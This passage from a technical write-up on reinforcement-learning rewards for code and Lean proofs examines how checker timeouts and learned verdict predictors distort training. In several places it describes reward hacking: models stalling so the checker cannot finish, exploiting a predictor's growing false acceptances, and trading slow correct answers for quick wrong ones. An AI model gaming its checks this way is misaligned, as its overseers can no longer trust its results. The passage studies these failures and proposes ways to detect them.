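Exclusion avoids punishing the two slow correct answers, but it gives the model a reason to stall. A wrong answer gets −1.00 if the check finishes and no penalty if it doesn't, so a model that cannot solve a problem does better by writing something the checker cannot finish. The closest evidence comes from answers cut off at a length cap. When Zhou and colleagues excluded those answers from all training, nearly all answers eventually hit the cap.

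Some trainers count cut-off answers as zeros in the group's average but don't train on them. The same can be done with answers whose checks don't finish. In the example, the answers whose checks finished then get +1.73 and −0.58, the same as when unfinished checks score zero, and the others get no update. This encourages correct answers whose checks finish, without directly lowering the probability of slow ones. Leaving answers out of the average as well is better suited to failures of the harness itself, such as a server crash.

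A second run with more time is the only one of these treatments that obtains real verdicts. How long it takes depends on the slowest answers. The audit by Milikic and colleagues covered the equivalent of 24 training steps, with an average of 36 timeouts per step. Rechecking them with a 600-second limit would recover about 19 valid proofs per step, but about three checks per step would still be unfinished. If training waits for them, most steps would take about 1,650 seconds instead of 1,050, and the rechecks would correct the reward of 2% of rollouts.

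The harness could run the second checks in the background and apply the rewards one or two steps later. The model would then learn from answers written by a slightly older version of itself, which most training systems tolerate for a few steps. A second limit of two or three minutes would also use less compute, though the audit does not show how many proofs it would recover.

### Credit for the tests passed before the timeout

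For programs, another option is to reward the share of tests passed, because a program that times out on a large test may already have passed many smaller ones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compared this reward with the usual all-or-nothing one, using three models and two training algorithms, and found no consistent benefit. Its main 7B model, trained with GRPO, solved 40.9% of problems with one attempt and 55.6% with 16 under the pass-rate reward, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% under the all-or-nothing reward.

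In one of its examples, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies the whole grid into a single enormous number, then divides it for each position. It passed 84% of the tests before timing out. Another program was closer to the right method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore made the brute-force program more likely and the nearly correct one less likely.

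The team asked a language model to sort the failed programs for 392 problems into those that needed small repairs and those that were on the wrong track. The second group included programs that were too slow. The model found both kinds for 318 problems, and for 116 of these, the best program on the wrong track passed more tests than the best repairable one. The result varied little when the team changed the model or its instructions.

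This argument assumes that speed matters. If the limit exists only to cap compute use and the slow program's logic is sound, the program is correct, and a reward of 0.84 is more accurate than 0.

### Predicting the verdict

Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. In their best predictor, an 8B model first estimates the probability that the proof is valid. If the estimate is below 50%, the predictor rejects the proof. Otherwise, a 4B model copies out the proof and inserts the intermediate goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The predictor accepts the proof only if this copy contains no error messages.

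In the hybrid reward, Lean and the predictor start on the same 1,024 rollouts at the same time. Lean keeps its 60-second limit, while the predictor runs on the eight GPUs that otherwise train the model. The predictor finishes after about 90 seconds, when Lean has returned verdicts on about 43% of the rollouts. The harness keeps those verdicts, cancels the remaining checks, and uses the predictions for the other rollouts. Answers with no code or with forbidden commands get zero regardless of the prediction.

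The hybrid reward relies on predictions for 57% of rollouts, but only 3.5% exceeded 60 seconds in the audit, so most of the cancelled checks are not slow proofs. Many of those proofs were still waiting for a free process. The method therefore replaces many exact verdicts with approximate ones to save time, with the added benefit of recovering the timeouts.

| Source of the reward | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
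|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean only, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Hybrid, repeated with another seed | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Hybrid, with the 8B model as the only predictor | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Hybrid, with a small 0.4B predictor | 48.4% | 63.1% |
| Two-stage predictor only, no Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% |

Training steps took 720 seconds instead of 1,050, a 31% reduction. The hybrid model solved almost exactly as many problems with a single attempt as the model trained on Lean alone, and slightly more with 32 attempts. It also beat the model trained with a 13-second limit, which takes equally long per step, by 2.4 points on pass@1 and 2.7 on pass@32. The second seed makes it unlikely that the result was luck. Rewarding slow proofs may have kept pass@32 from falling by preserving some variety, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the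 other effects of using predictions.

The other rows show that the results depend heavily on the predictor. With the smallest one, the model ended up worse than before training. Dropping Lean entirely lowered pass@1 by about three points even with the best predictor, so the exact verdicts on 43% of rollouts were valuable.

### False rewards that grow during training

On the audited rollouts, the two-stage predictor accepted 371 of the 463 valid proofs that had timed out (80.1%), recovering about 15 rewards per training step. But in a replay of the hybrid method on the proofs that Lean had settled, 7.5% of the verdicts were wrong, about 73 per step, with errors in both directions. On its own, the predictor rejected 14.9% of the valid proofs and accepted 11.6% of the invalid ones.

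Those figures describe a fixed set of proofs. During training, the model learns from the predictor's mistakes, and its proofs change. Milikic and colleagues continued the runs to step 250 and checked the rollouts at three points with Lean. These are the shares of invalid proofs that each predictor accepted:

| Predictor | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
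| 8B model only | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| Small 0.4B model | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The benchmark scores above come from about step 170, before the last column. By step 250, the smallest predictor accepted nearly everything, so its approval no longer gave any information about a proof. The rise for the two-stage predictor slowed after step 125, but the experiment does not show whether it would stop in a longer run.

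These rates cover all rollouts, including those for which Lean had already returned a verdict. If Lean is as likely to return a verdict in time for invalid proofs as for others, the share of invalid proofs that earned a reward rose from about 10% to 16%. The true share could be higher if Lean takes longer to check invalid proofs.

The hybrid reward also gives the model a reason to write proofs that are slow to check, since a false reward is possible only when Lean doesn't finish first. There is little sign that the model exploited this against the two-stage predictor. Lean settled 42.8% of the rollouts at step 25 and 43.7% at step 250. With the smallest predictor, Lean's share fell from 36.7% to 28.5% and then recovered to 33.4%, but the share also depends on how quickly the predictor finishes.

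Milikic and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor on new Lean verdicts, which might slow the drift, but they did not test this. The verdicts that arrive within 90 seconds would be a poor sample because they leave out the slowest proofs, for which the harness depends entirely on predictions. A trainer would need to let Lean finish a random sample of the cancelled checks.

The method saves GPU time overall only if a team trains often enough. Training the predictor's two models took about 730 GPU-hours, not counting the labelling of 4.84 million programs. The hybrid reward saved about 130 GPU-hours in a one-epoch run, so a team would need six such runs to make up for the time spent training the predictor. A team with many more processors for Lean would save less.

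### Signs that a limit is affecting training

The harness should record the reason for every failure and the time every check took, including checks that passed, since passing times are particularly informative about the limit. If the limit is 10 seconds and almost all correct programs finish within 3, the limit probably excludes few of them. If 4% of correct programs take between 8 and 10 seconds, others very likely need 11 or 12. For memory, the equivalent measurement is the peak use of programs that pass.

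The harness can detect machine load by including a few reference solutions in every batch. Their code never changes, so if they take twice as long, the machine has slowed down. If one of them times out, the other timeouts from the same period are unreliable, and the harness can repeat those checks or treat them as having no verdict.

The most direct way to measure how many timed-out answers were correct is to rerun a random sample of timeouts with a much longer limit. With a sample of 100, a team can estimate the share of correct answers to within about ten percentage points. Even if every check ran for 600 seconds, 64 processes would finish the sample in 20 minutes, and they can run outside the training loop. Multiplying the share of correct answers by the timeout rate gives the share of all rollouts that were correct but lost their reward to a timeout. The team should repeat the estimate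 during training and break it down by problem, since the average can be low even when every correct answer to some problems times out.

Group statistics show how timeouts affect the updates. In some groups, every finished answer is correct and the only zeros come from timeouts, so the update can teach the model only speed. In others, all the rewards are zero and at least one answer timed out, so the limit may have removed the only useful signal. The share of groups without a signal is easy to log and can rise under stricter conditions. In the 7B runs of *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the share of batches skipped for lack of a signal rose from 25% to 28% when the team added larger tests, and to 32% when it also rewarded speed.

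A model's timeout rate can fall because it has learned faster methods or because it has replaced slow correct answers with quick wrong ones, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. To tell these apart, a team can evaluate saved versions of the model on a fixed set of problems under both the training limit and a much longer one. If the score rises under the training limit but stays flat or falls under the longer one, the model is adapting to the limit without solving more problems.
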